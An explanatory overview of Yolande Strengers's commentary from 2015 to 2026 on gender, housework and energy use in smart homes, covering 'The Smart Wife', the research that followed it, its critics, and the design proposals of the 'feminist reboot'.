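# Yolande Strengers on gendered AI and the smart home: her public commentary, 2015 to 2026

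## Who the smart home is for, and what it costs in energy: 2015 to 2019

Yolande Strengers is an Australian digital sociologist who studies how people live with digital technology. She is a professor at Monash University in Melbourne, and her profile there lists her research subjects as energy and sustainability, and equity and inclusion. She completed her doctorate in social science in 2010 at RMIT University, also in Melbourne, and was a research fellow there before she moved to Monash. Since 2015 she has also written and spoken for the public about the technology that companies sell for the home, often with Jenny Kennedy and Larissa Nicholls, both researchers at RMIT.

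A smart home has lights, appliances, heating or security that connect to the internet, so residents can automate them or control them remotely. Some residents do this through a voice assistant, software such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google Assistant that responds to spoken requests. For years, fewer people bought smart home systems than the industry had expected. Strengers thought this might be partly because of the kind of customer the industry had in mind.

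### The 2015 article

In 2015 Strengers wrote about the smart home for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. She and Nicholls had looked for housework in print and online articles about the smart home published since 2000, and found it in only a handful. Some articles mentioned fridges that text a shopping list or washing machines that send a message when the cycle ends, but hardly any mentioned the trip to the shops or the laundry itself. The smart fridge could also tell its owner how many cold beers were left, a feature Strengers presumed was for men. She concluded that the smart home is "primarily envisioned by and for men".

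She set this against the history of household machines. Manufacturers of vacuum cleaners and irons, and later of refrigerators and electric cookers, promised to free up women's time. The smart home, on her reading, promises leisure to men. In one of the articles, the house greets dad when he gets in: it plays his favourite music, boils the kettle, dims the lights to his liking and switches the television to the news. A magazine piece from 2000 joked that a man who shouts for the television and his dinner as he comes through the door will get nowhere without "a particularly servile spouse", and offered a smart home system in her place. (The piece addresses "you", so the man is an inference, though not a wild one.)

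Strengers connected these fantasies to the "wife drought", a phrase from the Australian journalist Annabel Crabb. Crabb argued that many working men have a wife who runs the household, either full-time or alongside a part-time job, while working women rarely have a partner who does the same. The obvious remedy is for men to do more at home or cut back at work. Strengers wrote that the smart home offers a way around this, because a household can buy a machine to do the work of a 1950s-style wife. She and Kennedy later based a book on this idea, which they called the "smart wife".

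She conceded that some of the articles were partly joking, that many women were buying and using the devices, that more were joining the industry, and that both sexes might gain from giving some chores to machines. She also pointed to research on "technology dads", whose phones and laptops let them work flexibly and look after their children. She was less hopeful about the usual remedy of drawing more women into technology degrees and jobs, since new recruits could end up building the same vision. She wanted the industry to treat skill in housework as a design resource and to hire people who study everyday life. She doubted that technology could ever replace a wife or a parent, or that anyone should want it to, because people get pleasure and meaning from caring for each other.

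All of this is based on writing about smart homes, most of it by men. That writing is decent evidence of how the industry imagines smart homes, but not of who uses the devices or how they affect housework.

### Inside 31 households

The article came out in the first year of a project that the Australian Research Council funded from 2015 to 2018. In the slides for a talk, *Saving energy in the smart home*, Strengers listed the project's parts as an analysis of 272 magazine and online articles, interviews with people in the Australian industry, and visits to 31 households.

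Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) reported on the visits in *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, which won a best paper award at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They interviewed 42 people, 25 men and 17 women, toured their homes and took photographs. Most were enthusiasts or early adopters, and nearly all the couples were heterosexual. Of the 31 Australian households, 27 owned their home, and 21 of the 24 that disclosed their income earned more than AU$104,000 a year. The team says its findings don't generalise. The chip maker Intel contributed funding, one of its researchers was a co-author, and the three themes in the title come from Intel's vision for the home.

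The researchers offer designers three challenges. One is the threat from inside the household. The person who controls the locks and cameras, usually a man, can use them against the others. One father secretly watched his children by camera to see whether they were doing their homework. The researchers found no abuse in these homes, though, and they describe the risk to women as a "logical extension" of what they saw, read alongside other people's research on domestic violence.

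Another challenge is that women often wanted different things from the technology than men did. Most of the women had little patience with glitches and wanted things to "just work", while men were often happy to tinker. Women were more enthusiastic about lighting, music and hosting, and about devices that helped them do several things at once. The authors put the burden on designers, rather than on women to "catch up" with men. One exception to the pattern was Angela, a chief executive and single mother who ran her household through Google Home. She had switched its voice to a man's so that her two sons would not grow up giving orders to a woman.

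### Digital housekeeping

The remaining challenge is digital housekeeping, the work of installing, updating and repairing a household's connected technology. Men did most of it in the 31 homes. One of them, Gabriel, spent up to 12 hours a week on what he called his hobby. Another, Johnno, had less time for other chores because of it. From cases like these, Strengers and her co-authors suggested that when a man spends an evening fixing the smart lights, cooking and minding the children may fall back to the woman, though nobody had timed the chores.

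Line Kryger Aagaard, a Danish housing researcher, studied the same question in 15 homes in 2020. For *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (2022), she interviewed 14 men and 12 women and found that men were in charge of the technology in nearly every home. Her recruitment partly accounts for this, since she found nine of the households through Facebook groups for enthusiasts, where only men replied. The effect on other housework varied. Adam, who had never watered the plants, took over the watering once he had sensors that sent him reminders. He also took over the vacuuming and mowing, which robots now did under his direction. John programmed a small cube so that his wife Connie, who has weak joints and a poor memory, could shake it to lock the door, lower the blind and switch off the kitchen lights. Noticing what someone needs and arranging for it is housework that usually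 falls to women. But Erik and Nadia said their old roles had hardened. Most participants said the division of tasks hadn't changed, while many of the men reported spending more time on the technology than before. Aagaard thinks this probably leaves them less time for other chores, but says her interviews can't confirm this and calls for studies of time use.

Survey figures support the claim that men do more of the digital housekeeping. It is plausible that women pick up other chores as a result, but this has not been measured. Indra Mckie, who interviewed 12 families for a doctorate at the University of Technology Sydney, cites two surveys in a 2025 article on the UTS website. In one, by the security company Kaspersky, 72% of men said they set up their family's smart devices, against 47% of women. The gap is clear, but 47% is far more women than one would guess from interviews with enthusiasts.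 In the other, Australian women did almost four hours more housework a week than men, even in households where the women worked full-time. Women did more of the housework long before anyone owned a smart speaker, so this survey doesn't show whether the devices widened the gap.

### The energy argument

Washing, cooking and heating use energy, which connects Strengers's two subjects. Governments and energy companies like the smart home because it might cut that use. On the *Smart homes* page of its energy website, the Australian government tells readers that automated appliances can save them energy and money. Industry proponents have put the saving at 10 to 25% of the household bill. Strengers, Nicholls and two British colleagues, Janine Morley and Mike Hazas, called such figures "largely speculative" in *The hidden energy cost of smart homes* (2016), an article for The Conversation that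 the energy news site One Step Off The Grid republished. Hardly anyone had compared homes before and after smart technology was installed. The four described three "hidden" impacts that the estimates leave out.

The first is new hardware and updates. Connected devices use electricity in the networks and data centres that carry their data, and software that dates quickly may lead people to replace a fridge or washing machine that still works. The authors quoted an estimate that the internet's servers produced about 2% of global emissions, as much as the airlines, but admitted connected homes were a small and largely unknown part of it.

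The new needs that smart homes create may matter more. People who can have every room at the right temperature may come to expect it, much as the washing machine raised standards of cleanliness. The home automation company Lutron was selling "pleasance", a blend of comfort, romance and peace of mind, through products such as mood lighting. Each gadget uses little power, but it adds to what the household already has and is often on standby all day.

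Smart home devices also provide services that households didn't have before, such as monitoring sleep through the mattress, streaming video of the dog to a phone, and turning on lights to deter burglars while everyone is out.

A smart plug can reduce a household's energy use or increase it. Suppose a woman has a two-kilowatt heater on a smart plug, which she can switch from her phone. Once a month she leaves for work with the heater on and turns it off from the train, which saves six hours of heating, or 12 kilowatt-hours. On each of 20 working days she also turns it on half an hour before she gets home. This uses 20 kilowatt-hours (a little less in practice, because the heater then has less to do later in the evening), so the plug raises her monthly consumption by about eight kilowatt-hours. If she preheats the room only on the five coldest days, she uses an extra five kilowatt-hours and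 saves seven overall. These figures are invented, but Strengers reports in her slides that one Melbourne resident, in a trial she ran with Nicholls, used a smart plug this way to avoid the "initial discomfort of being freezing in the house on entry".

Strengers and Nicholls (2017) reported the results of that trial in *‘Smart home’ gadgets*. They gave smart plugs and bulbs to 46 volunteer households in Victoria and South Australia. A quarter never tried to install them, a quarter tried and failed, a quarter gave up after a while and a quarter kept using them. No household used them to move consumption to cheaper hours, although most said their electricity cost less at night. The trial did not measure energy use, so it could not show the net effect on their bills. Nicholls also saw a problem of fairness, telling Gus McCubbing of RMIT's student magazine, for *Smart home devices may actually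 increase energy use*, that the energy industry was counting on households to respond to new electricity prices with devices like these.

In *Resource Man* (2013), a chapter of her book on smart energy technology, Strengers introduced her name for the customer the industry is counting on. Resource Man reads his consumption data, responds rationally to prices and manages his home the way an engineer or an economist would. Wessman and Olsen, in *That's the Smell of Peacetime*, quote her fuller definition, in which he weighs costs, kilowatt-hours and greenhouse gas emissions. He is a caricature, though some of the men in the 31 households came fairly close to him. Strengers objects to planning a power grid around him, because women still do most of the domestic work that uses energy and few people of either sex want to manage their home like a small utility. When Australian households got smart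 meters, most "didn't engage with the data at all", she told Anne Delaney in *Smart tech, dumb assumptions* (2025). Other researchers looked for Resource Man among members of an energy cooperative, where he was most likely to be found. The members had a platform for monitoring, planning and sharing their energy, but *Is the Resource Man coming home* reports that they kept up none of these activities.

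Strengers took both arguments to policymakers in 2019, in a paper for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, which was studying the internet of things (everyday objects with an internet connection). Strengers, Nicholls and Pink (2019), in *Energy Consumption and Novel Social Experiences of IoT*, note that the thermostat maker Nest found overall savings when it tested its product in American homes, but higher consumption in over 30% of them. Some of those homes would have used more anyway, for example after a baby was born or someone started working from home, so the figure doesn't measure how many used more because of the thermostat. The paper gives a stronger reason to expect higher consumption in Australia, where many people heat or cool a room only when they need to. A thermostat that holds the whole house at a steady temperature could easily use more energy than that. Women may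 also have less say over heating that a man installed and runs from his phone, even where they spend more time at home.

Their advice went beyond gadgets. They wanted governments to account for the energy effects of policies that aren't nominally about energy, such as health officials' advice to stay in and run the air conditioner on hot days, when the grid is under most strain. They also suggested free vouchers for activities away from home at those hours, and appeals to things people already care about, such as their pets.

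By 2020 Kennedy and Strengers were looking beyond the home. In *Voice assistants*, an extract from their book published in BBC Science Focus, they trace an Amazon Echo speaker from mines, factories and data centres to the waste dump, relying on *Anatomy of an AI System*, a 2018 map of those connections by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler. They compare Alexa to the Borg, the *Star Trek* species that absorbs everyone it meets. They call the idea that Alexa conserves resources "a dubious claim at best" and say it holds only if you ignore what happens outside the home. They don't tell readers to throw Alexa out, but they support right-to-repair laws and want companies held responsible for the whole supply chain. The extract makes a case for measuring a speaker's full environmental impact but gives no figure for it, and without one readers can't tell whether the energy the speaker saves by turning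 off lights makes up for that impact.

### Measured savings

Several groups have since taken measurements inside the home, and the largest test covers thermostats. For *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, Clapp and colleagues gave smart thermostats to a random subset of 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for one, and followed all the households for 18 months. Engineering models predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. Electricity use fell by 0.09% and gas use rose by 1.70%, and neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. This may be because people overrode their own settings about 1.7 times a day, usually in the wasteful direction, according to the thermostat logs. Households that chose efficient settings showed roughly the savings that the engineers had predicted, although those households may differ in other ways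 too.

Moeller (2024), in *Is it a match?*, found a similar shortfall in Germany. He metered 137 new apartments for two years, with tenants who had not chosen the technology. The system was a pilot still in development, and it did not deliver the savings its designers intended. Advocates of such systems often claim savings of up to 30%. The designers had assumed that people want their rooms evenly warm, but many of the tenants did not want this.

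Robot vacuum cleaners come closest to the pattern Strengers described in 2016. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson (2026), in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand*, followed ten British homes before, during and after a trial. People spent 45% less time cleaning floors by hand, but the floors were cleaned 32% more often, and total cleaning time, including the robot's, rose by 189%. The energy used directly for cleaning fell in some homes and rose in others. Standby use was clearer in the one household covered by Ericsson's *Just measure it* (2026), where three smart speakers used 66 kilowatt-hours a year, 58 of them on standby.

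So Strengers was right to distrust the 10 to 25% figure. The evidence is much weaker for the stronger suggestion that smart homes push consumption up, since the best experiment found an effect close to zero and the increases come from particular devices in particular homes. These studies also miss most of her first hidden impact, because a household's meter doesn't measure the energy used by data centres or factories. The devices may still be useful for shifting demand to other hours, which is a large part of what energy companies want from them. Blonz and colleagues (2025) accept that a smart thermostat may save nothing by itself, but they cite research in which automated thermostats made households respond more to prices that change through the day. Because the thermostats made the adjustments automatically, residents didn't have to become Resource Man.

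## The case against the "smart wife": 2020 and 2021

In September 2020 MIT Press published *The Smart Wife*, by Strengers and Kennedy. Strengers had been saying since 2015 that the industry was offering households a machine in place of a 1950s-style wife. In the book, she and Kennedy ask why so many of these machines have women's names and voices, and how that might affect real women.

The question was already in the news. *I'd blush if I could* (West, Kraut and Ei Chew, 2019), a report on women's digital skills for UNESCO, takes its title from Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. By April 2019, a month before the report came out, Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that". EQUALS, a coalition that worked on the report with UNESCO, thought Siri was still as submissive as in 2011. The report advised companies to stop making assistants female by default and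 to program them to discourage insults, according to SC Magazine's *UNESCO releases set of recommendations designed to promote gender equality*.

Strengers and Kennedy spent about a year explaining the book to the public, and their emphasis changed with the audience. *Who needs a wife?*, a Monash University panel with Annabel Crabb, started with working parents who have dinner to cook and homework to supervise. *Male-Order Brides*, an extract in the online magazine Slate, discussed sex robots at length. *Do Siri and Alexa need a feminist reboot?* (2020), an interview with the German broadcaster DW, turned to European research funding and technical standards. Strengers and Kennedy also gave a livestreamed talk for Town Hall Seattle (2020), in Amazon's home city, and an interview for Talks at Google, which Nickels reported in *Why smart home devices need a feminist reboot* (2021). The Guardian's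 UK technology editor, Alex Hern, presented two episodes on the subject, *Do smart assistants need a feminist reboot?* (2020), for the newspaper's science podcast.

### What counts as a smart wife

Wifework is the housework, care and emotional support traditionally expected of a wife. Maushart (2001) had already used the word, in *Wifework*, for the physical, emotional and organisational labour that wives put into a marriage, whether or not they also have a job. A smart wife is AI, a robot or a connected device that does some of this work. Kennedy gave the broadest definition to the gadget site Digital Trends for *It's time to give Siri, Alexa, and other smart home devices a feminist reboot*, describing a smart wife as anything designed for "any kind of wifely role in the home".

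The "smart wife" category includes Alexa, Siri and Google Home, as well as robot vacuums, smart washing machines and care robots. More extreme examples include Azuma Hikari, a Japanese voice assistant in the form of a blue-haired anime hologram in a glass tube. Strengers and Kennedy say Hikari greets its "master" when he gets home and messages him during the day to ask him to come back early. Harmony, a sex robot from the American company RealDoll, has 18 personality traits to choose from, including jealousy and insecurity, and remembers its owner's favourite food.

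Some of these devices are on the list because of what they do, and others because of how they look or sound. A smart washing machine, for example, does wifework but has no name or voice. Most of Strengers and Kennedy's objections therefore apply to only part of their list, mainly the voice assistants and the robots with women's bodies. They blur this distinction a little by writing "she" for smart wives in general, partly as a joke. Owners blur it too, and a common name for a robot vacuum is Rosie, after the robot maid in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*.

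The book draws on the Australian home visits, industry interviews and article analysis. Paxling's review in the journal Tecnoscienza, titled *The Smart Wife*, also lists promotional videos. These sources are good evidence of how companies present the devices and how people talk about them at home, but they can't show whether the devices change the way anyone treats women. The authors infer that effect, partly from other people's research on how humans respond to computers.

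### Why the voices are female

When DW's interviewer asked why voice assistants seemed so prone to bias, Strengers called the female persona "a deliberate strategy" to help people like the devices and let them into their homes. People are more comfortable with a machine that does traditionally feminine work, she said, if it also has a feminine form. She thought companies had largely chosen the persona on purpose, for a commercial reason that "makes a lot of sense really", whereas talk of unconscious bias suggests that nobody intended it.

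Most readers in 2019 would have met a different explanation. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* summarised the UNESCO report as blaming the shortage of women in the technical teams. Strengers and Kennedy also make that point, noting that men held over 75% of American programming jobs in 2017 and made up 90% of Google's AI research staff. Both explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about hiring more women. A more mixed team might catch the stereotype if male designers simply failed to notice it, but if a female voice helps to sell speakers, a team of women would be under the same pressure to use one.

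Amazon has come close to confirming the part about intent. In *The Alexa Personality*, its guidelines for outside developers, the company says it presents Alexa's gender in a way that "builds stronger affinity" while avoiding harmful stereotypes. Google's team, however, wanted a male voice for the 2016 Google Assistant and used a female one for technical reasons, according to The Next Web's *Why Alexa and not Alexander?*, which traces the problem to historical biases. Google's story doesn't refute Strengers, because a company can inherit a female voice from older technology and then find that customers like it, but it does mean that "deliberate strategy" describes some companies better than others.

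### The type of woman

In *Help or hindrance?*, an article in her university's magazine, Monash Lens, Strengers objected that the assistant "portrays a particular type, and does that en masse around the world". The type is pleasant, compliant, white and there to please other people. She said a female voice isn't necessarily the problem. She told Digital Trends much the same, calling the type a dated form of femininity and only one of many.

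Siri reached nearly 150 million iPhones in its first year. Strengers and Kennedy argue that this reach let a single company, with little input from women, set the world's expectations of what an assistant should be like. Other companies also gave their assistants characters. Facebook named one Moneypenny, after the secretary in the James Bond films, and Microsoft's Ms. Dewey had a reputation for being flirtatious. The companies had retired both by 2020.

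There was also direct evidence of compliance. A Quartz reporter spent weeks directing sexual insults at Alexa, Siri, Cortana and Google Home, and published the results in February 2017. When the reporter called Alexa a slut, it answered "well, thanks for the feedback". The reporter recalled this a year later in Quartz's *Amazon’s Alexa is now a feminist*, by which time Amazon had changed its approach.

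This part of the case has aged fastest. Amazon tells developers that it avoids making Alexa seem "subservient, apologetic, desperate to help, or overly eager". Alexa answers marriage proposals by saying it doesn't want to be tied down, and when asked its gender, it says that as an AI it has none. Amazon also stops other organisations from calling Alexa "she", because so many had used the pronoun in marketing that reinforced negative stereotypes of women, which is roughly what Strengers and Kennedy objected to. But the guidelines only describe what Amazon wants, and it still wants an assistant that is warm, humble and patient. Most customers would want those qualities in an assistant with any voice. Whether they make Alexa seem like a compliant woman depends on how much people hear it as a woman.

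In the Slate extract, Strengers and Kennedy write that the way companies portray these devices affects how people treat them, and that this is "reflected back in how we treat people in general", particularly women. Kennedy was more careful with Digital Trends. She explained that her worry was that mistreating a sex robot "feeds the culture" by making abuse of something feminine seem normal, not that it hurts the robot's feelings. She didn't say that a man who mistreats a sex robot will go on to do the same to a woman, which would be a less believable claim but a much easier one to test.

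### Who gets the blame

In publicity for the book, Strengers recalls doing fieldwork in people's homes three or four years before it was published, when Alexa and Google Home were new. During interviews, a female voice would answer her question or join in the conversation. Her hosts often apologised for it, saying it was "glitchy" or not as clever as they had hoped. In BroadAgenda's *Alexa and Siri?* (2020), a version of the Monash Lens article rewritten in her own voice, she says she was fascinated by the impulse to blame the female persona, even in jest, instead of the people who designed the technology.

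Journalists did this too. When users found a way to make Siri swear, reporters wrote that Siri had "a bad mouth", according to Digital Trends, and said little about Apple. Strengers and Kennedy also cite the American fighter pilots who nicknamed a female cockpit voice "Bitchin' Betty" because it became louder and sterner when they ignored it. Strengers and Kennedy think each such episode makes it slightly easier to believe the old idea that women are a bit dim or a bit of a nag.

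In 2021 Strengers devoted an essay to the subject on NBC Think, NBC's opinion site, headlined *Amazon Echo's Alexa is programmed to always apologize*, "especially when it's not her fault". When an assistant says sorry for a failure, it accepts blame, in a woman's voice, for its engineers' mistake. Alexa will probably seem apologetic if it says sorry every time it mishears, even if Amazon doesn't want that.

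Strengers saw people apologise for a device. She interprets this as having something to do with the device's femininity, but a home visit can't show whether she is right, because every assistant she encountered had a similar voice and there was no male one for comparison. People also apologise to guests for appliances that aren't feminine, such as a slow kettle. The anecdote does show how easily the conversation stays on the device and never gets to Amazon or Google.

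Users don't always blame the device. *She's not listening they are* (Hertog and Fetterolf, 2023) reports on interviews with 16 American Alexa users in their twenties and thirties, conducted between November 2020 and July 2021. These users blamed Amazon and technology companies in general for data collection, rather than Alexa. Perhaps people blame the device for a wrong answer and the company for spying. Either way, Strengers's observation seems to describe a habit around glitches more than a general rule.

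### The company behind the voice

When DW asked about trust, Kennedy focused on privacy. She said people usually ask whether they trust the device, when they should ask whether they trust "the corporation behind the woman". That corporation is collecting their data, and in her view the female voice helps to hide it. In their BBC Science Focus extract, Kennedy and Strengers argue that Alexa's soothing voice also keeps people from thinking about the mines, factories and waste dumps associated with the device.

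Strengers had made a longer version of the argument in *Smart wife in crisis*, early in the pandemic and before the book was out. The essay opens with Alexa helping people order groceries and teaching children to wash their hands for 20 seconds. It then describes how Amazon benefits. Households stuck at home and ordering essentials online are easy to sell to, and lonely people may confide in a speaker. Strengers reminds readers of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a therapist by turning people's statements back into questions. Its creator was surprised at how personally they took it. Unlike ELIZA, Alexa is connected to a company's servers. Strengers accepts that some people would benefit from such digital care, but says it comes with an agenda beyond their wellbeing.

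The essay raises suspicion about how companies might use what people tell their speakers. Strengers gives an example of advertisers targeting women when their self-image was low, but she doesn't show Amazon doing anything of the kind with Alexa. Only the claim that *feminine* likability does the hiding depends on gender, so most of the argument would also work if Alexa had a man's voice.

Hertog and Fetterolf's interviews support a modified version of this argument. Their participants tended to say "she" when they spoke well of Alexa and "it" when they were talking about Amazon. They pictured the assistant as a kind of "feminized secretary", separate from the company, which helped them feel secure with it in the house. But many were certain that Amazon was collecting their data, and some switched the speaker off for private conversations. The persona made Amazon easier to live with without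 hiding it from them, which from a privacy campaigner's point of view may be just as bad. With 16 users and no male-voiced assistant for comparison, the study can't separate the effect of a woman's voice from the effect of a friendly one.

### Whether couples stop sharing the housework

Strengers and Kennedy think these devices have come at a bad time. More women are in paid work, and many people have become more open to men doing housework and care, but companies have now begun to sell devices that promise to relieve everyone of that work. In BroadAgenda, Strengers worries that the technology "potentially halts some of that progress".

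Strengers's argument is roughly that a couple who argue about cleaning the floors can settle it by having one of them do more, or they can buy a robot and leave their shares of the housework unchanged. The same person still does the cooking and laundry and remembers the birthdays. In the pandemic essay, Strengers writes that delegating wifework to a device "dodges questions about whose job it is". The device's female voice also suggests that the job is a woman's. Kennedy told Digital Trends that digital housekeeping could make the division of housework more unequal.

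The argument is neat but has less support than any of their other claims, as they acknowledge by writing "potentially". Knowing that a device had halted progress would require knowing what the couple would have done without it. Aagaard's interviews in Danish homes gave evidence for and against it. A robot vacuum may also simply leave less housework to divide and change nothing else.

Strengers told Monash Lens that some digital and robot helpers were useful and innovative, and that she wasn't calling all of them "terrible and a waste of time". Strengers and Kennedy point out that women might gain most from care robots, because they live longer and are more likely to develop dementia. But Strengers said that no machine can fully replace the emotional and social care that a person gives, and that governments and families still have to decide who will provide it.

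### Objections

Strengers and Kennedy don't deny that people like the female voices, but they argue that the preference is itself a product of the stereotype. The book's description, reproduced on the Victorian Government's page *Why smart home devices need a feminist reboot*, includes the sceptic's question, "so what?" Most people find a female satnav warmer and more pleasant, they write, yet trust its directions less. People prefer a female assistant for housework or talk about relationships. This preference follows the old division of labour so closely that it isn't much like preferring one colour of speaker over another, and companies that cater to it strengthen the stereotype it came from.

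The first half of that answer is convincing, but the authors don't have evidence for the second. People who grew up with a stereotype may keep it whatever their smart speaker sounds like, and if so, the voice reflects the stereotype but does little extra harm.

A blunter objection is that a smart speaker isn't a woman. The Next Web's *Say it with me* (2018) made it more than two years before the book, after Alexa refused to define the word "bitch" for a user. It argued that smart speakers represent neither women nor men, "even if people insist on treating them as such", and that the trouble comes from calling them "she". It proposed letting customers choose a voice and having people remind each other that software isn't human. Strengers and Kennedy would agree that software isn't human, but their argument depends on people treating it as if it were. They cite decades of research in which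 users gave personalities to computers, and sometimes a gender to machines that had none, and they doubt that a reminder would stop anyone.

Reviewers disagreed about how significant the critique was. In *The Smart Wife*, a review for Times Higher Education, Rottenberg (2020) called it "trenchant – if somewhat predictable", since in her view nobody should be surprised that machines built for household work are made feminine. She still thought it important because it shows how new technology continues the long-standing undervaluing of housework and care.

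The historian of technology Rachel Maines was much less persuaded. In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023), she found "a great deal of speculation" about what might happen and very little on how to measure what had happened. She wrote that people swore at household machines long before the machines could answer, and that her late father-in-law, a millwright, was sure swearing made machinery run better. She also asked why the book has nothing on the industrial robots that have built cars for decades. She questioned whether people who swear at those robots would start abusing human car workers, and whether it would matter if the robot had a woman's voice.

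She means the questions as a challenge, but the last one fairly describes the missing experiment. The millwright shows that people abuse machines that aren't gendered, but not that a woman's name and voice make no difference. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same machine with different voices and watch how they treat it and then each other. Some have since tried parts of this. On the evidence of 2020, though, Maines was right that the claim about harm to women was a conjecture.

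She was more willing to accept the book's warnings about security. She thought there was solid evidence that hackers can break into smart speakers, that stalkers can use them, and that assistants have ordered goods nobody wanted. But she couldn't see how a feminist redesign would reduce these risks.

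## What she asks of companies and governments

*Choose Your Own Smart Wife*, a workshop exercise by Kennedy and Strengers built around a passage from the book, describes two ways forward: society can "divorce" the smart wife, or everyone involved with her can change. Kennedy and Strengers want everyone to change, rather than for people to stop buying smart wives. The feminist reboot is their set of proposals for how people should design, portray and discuss these devices.

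Rottenberg called this choice pragmatic, since Strengers and Kennedy ask for neither the end of smart wives nor the end of capitalism. Paxling noticed a tension, which Strengers and Kennedy admit. The book objects to how much of the planet's resources these devices use, and a better assistant in more homes would use more. They think they can work inside the market and still challenge it.

### Five proposals

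The full version is a nine-step manifesto. When DW asked what a reboot would mean in practice, the authors talked mostly about five changes.

Companies decide the personality of the devices they make. Strengers told Digital Trends that giving a device a new voice or shape doesn't change its personality, and that a device can be likable without being sweet and compliant. One example is KAI, a chatbot that Jacqueline Feldman, who has a background in literature, wrote to have the personality of a bot. It steers people away from sexual suggestions and questions about its gender. In the workshop exercise, participants likewise start with personality. They write the speech a home system uses to introduce itself, including what it won't do, and choose a voice only after they have made most of the important decisions.

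Film and television would have to offer a wider range of artificial helpers. Strengers argues that roboticists and AI developers get their ideas from science fiction, and Monash Lens reports that Rosie from *The Jetsons* inspired the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But in *Она*, a Russian review of the book, Порфирьева (2021) describes Rosie as rather tough and says she sometimes voices her opinions. The Roomba reproduces Rosie's housework without her opinions, and new characters won't help much if companies keep borrowing so selectively.

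Journalists have the easiest job. When Siri swears, they can write about Apple, and an editor could make that change tomorrow at no cost.

Kennedy wants companies to consider gender and diversity from the start of a project. She said they tend to build the product first and then have a diversity team do a "usability patch up". DW's interviewer mentioned the European Space Agency, which had one woman among its top 11 managers. Kennedy considered that a problem, along with everything that had led to it. Strengers also wants anthropologists and sociologists on the teams that make AI.

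Governments can push for this through the research they fund. From 2021 the European Commission required projects funded by Horizon Europe, its research programme, to consider gender, and its examples included virtual assistants, chatbots and social robots. Strengers called the rule "a fantastic move" because researchers often leave gender out. It reminded her of *Invisible Women*, Caroline Criado-Perez's book about the absence of women from research data. Unlike the other proposals, the rule is tied to funding, but it applies only to people who take European grants, so a company that develops a speaker with its own money can ignore it.

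The last proposal is Kennedy's verification scheme, which would tell buyers something about how a company designed a device and whom it serves. Her test was whether the device can help everyone in the household or really only suits "a white man". Somebody would have to run the scheme, and companies would have to submit their products to it. Part of it looks feasible, since a tester could have people of different ages, sexes and accents give a smart speaker the same hundred commands and publish how many it got right for each group. Kennedy also wanted the scheme to cover the kinds of representation a device perpetuates, which is much harder to score. The Biden administration planned a comparable label for smart home products, the US Cyber Trust Mark, but it covers only security, where testers can check a product against a list of known weaknesses.

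### A man's voice for the grocery order

Strengers doesn't think it is enough to change the assistant's voice, which is the remedy most people think of first. In a family with two children, for example, the mother might notice that the milk is low, remember that one child no longer eats bananas, plan meals until Thursday and tell the smart speaker what to order. A woman's voice confirms the order and apologises for mistakes. If the father switches the speaker to a man's voice, the mother still does the noticing, remembering and planning.

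When a family switches its smart speaker to a male voice, the children hear a man take the orders. Angela, a single mother in Strengers's home visits, switched hers for this reason. The speaker's mistakes also no longer seem to be a woman's, and the family may stop calling it "she".

If the speaker has a male or genderless voice, the mother still has to notice that the milk is running out, and the retailer still gets the sale and a record of what the family eats. The speaker also follows the same script, so it is as patient and apologetic as before. Kennedy told DW that changing the voice misses one of the main problems, which is the kind of work these devices do in the home and how little people value that work or those who have usually done it. A male assistant also fits the industry's picture of the home as well as a female one does, since Kennedy said that picture still has a heterosexual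 couple in it.

Another difficulty with a genderless voice is that people may not hear it as genderless. Copenhagen Pride, several Danish technology companies and an advertising agency developed one called Q, which they hoped to pitch to Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Q speaks at 145 to 175 hertz, a range that scientists chose so that listeners would hear neither a man nor a woman, but Real Life's *Spoken For* argues that the result still isn't neutral. Порфирьева retells one example from the book, about Pepper, a Japanese robot of no particular gender. Samuel Burke interviewed Pepper for CNN, called the meeting a first date and asked whether it was a boy or a girl. Pepper answered that it was only a robot. Burke, who was playing for laughs, still treated it as female, and when it broke down and a second Pepper replaced it, he joked that this was the advantage of dating robots.

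Strengers and her co-author do not want to remove femininity from the devices altogether. Порфирьева explains that they would rather make the smart wife "queer", so that she no longer fits the conventional role and might even raise the standing of women and wives. The Victorian Government listing for their talk at Google describes the aim as revaluing femininity "in all her glorious diversity". If companies simply took women's voices off household machines, housework would keep its low status.

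All of this shows that the switch is insufficient, but there is still a good case for it. Several of the book's objections depend on the voice, including those to the apologies in a woman's voice and the suggestion that housework is a woman's job. If the harm comes from millions of small repetitions, a company can stop most of them with one software update, while new films and a more mixed workforce will take decades. It is also a bit unfair to criticize a voice setting for failing to redistribute the housework, which no setting on a speaker could do. A company could change the voice this year and work on the personality afterwards, though there is a risk that it would consider the problem solved after the first step.

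### Google, roboticists and designers

In 2021 Strengers and Kennedy presented the reboot to people who might carry it out. They discussed it with Jan Schneider for Talks at Google, a speaker series run by one of the companies they criticise. In May Strengers was a guest on a robotics podcast, Exaptec's *Let's talk robotics with Associate Prof Yolande Strengers*, after winning a Women in AI award for Australia and New Zealand. The episode's page lists Intel, a bank and two electricity network companies among her past and current research partners, so she has worked with industry as well as criticised it. The page also refers listeners to a paper on what designers can learn from sexual consent.

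Strengers et al. presented that paper at the CHI conference in 2021, and it contains the most detailed design advice of anything connected with the reboot. It starts from a feminist model in which consent is something people keep negotiating and can withdraw. Under this model, consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific (FRIES). The box people tick when setting up a smart speaker does badly on nearly all of these conditions, because they have already paid for the speaker, few of them read the terms, and one tick covers everything it will do for years.

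The authors looked for a better consent process in erotic play, where partners have worked out ways to keep checking with each other. They call their guideline TEASE, for traffic lights, establishing an ongoing dialogue, aftercare, safewords and explicating soft and hard limits. Strengers and Jathan Sadowski presented the idea to the general public in an opinion piece for ABC News in Australia. Nickels (2021), in *How sexual consent can help us design better technology*, summarises it as an argument against asking for a one-time "yes" or "no" at sign-up, with smart fridges and voice assistants as examples.

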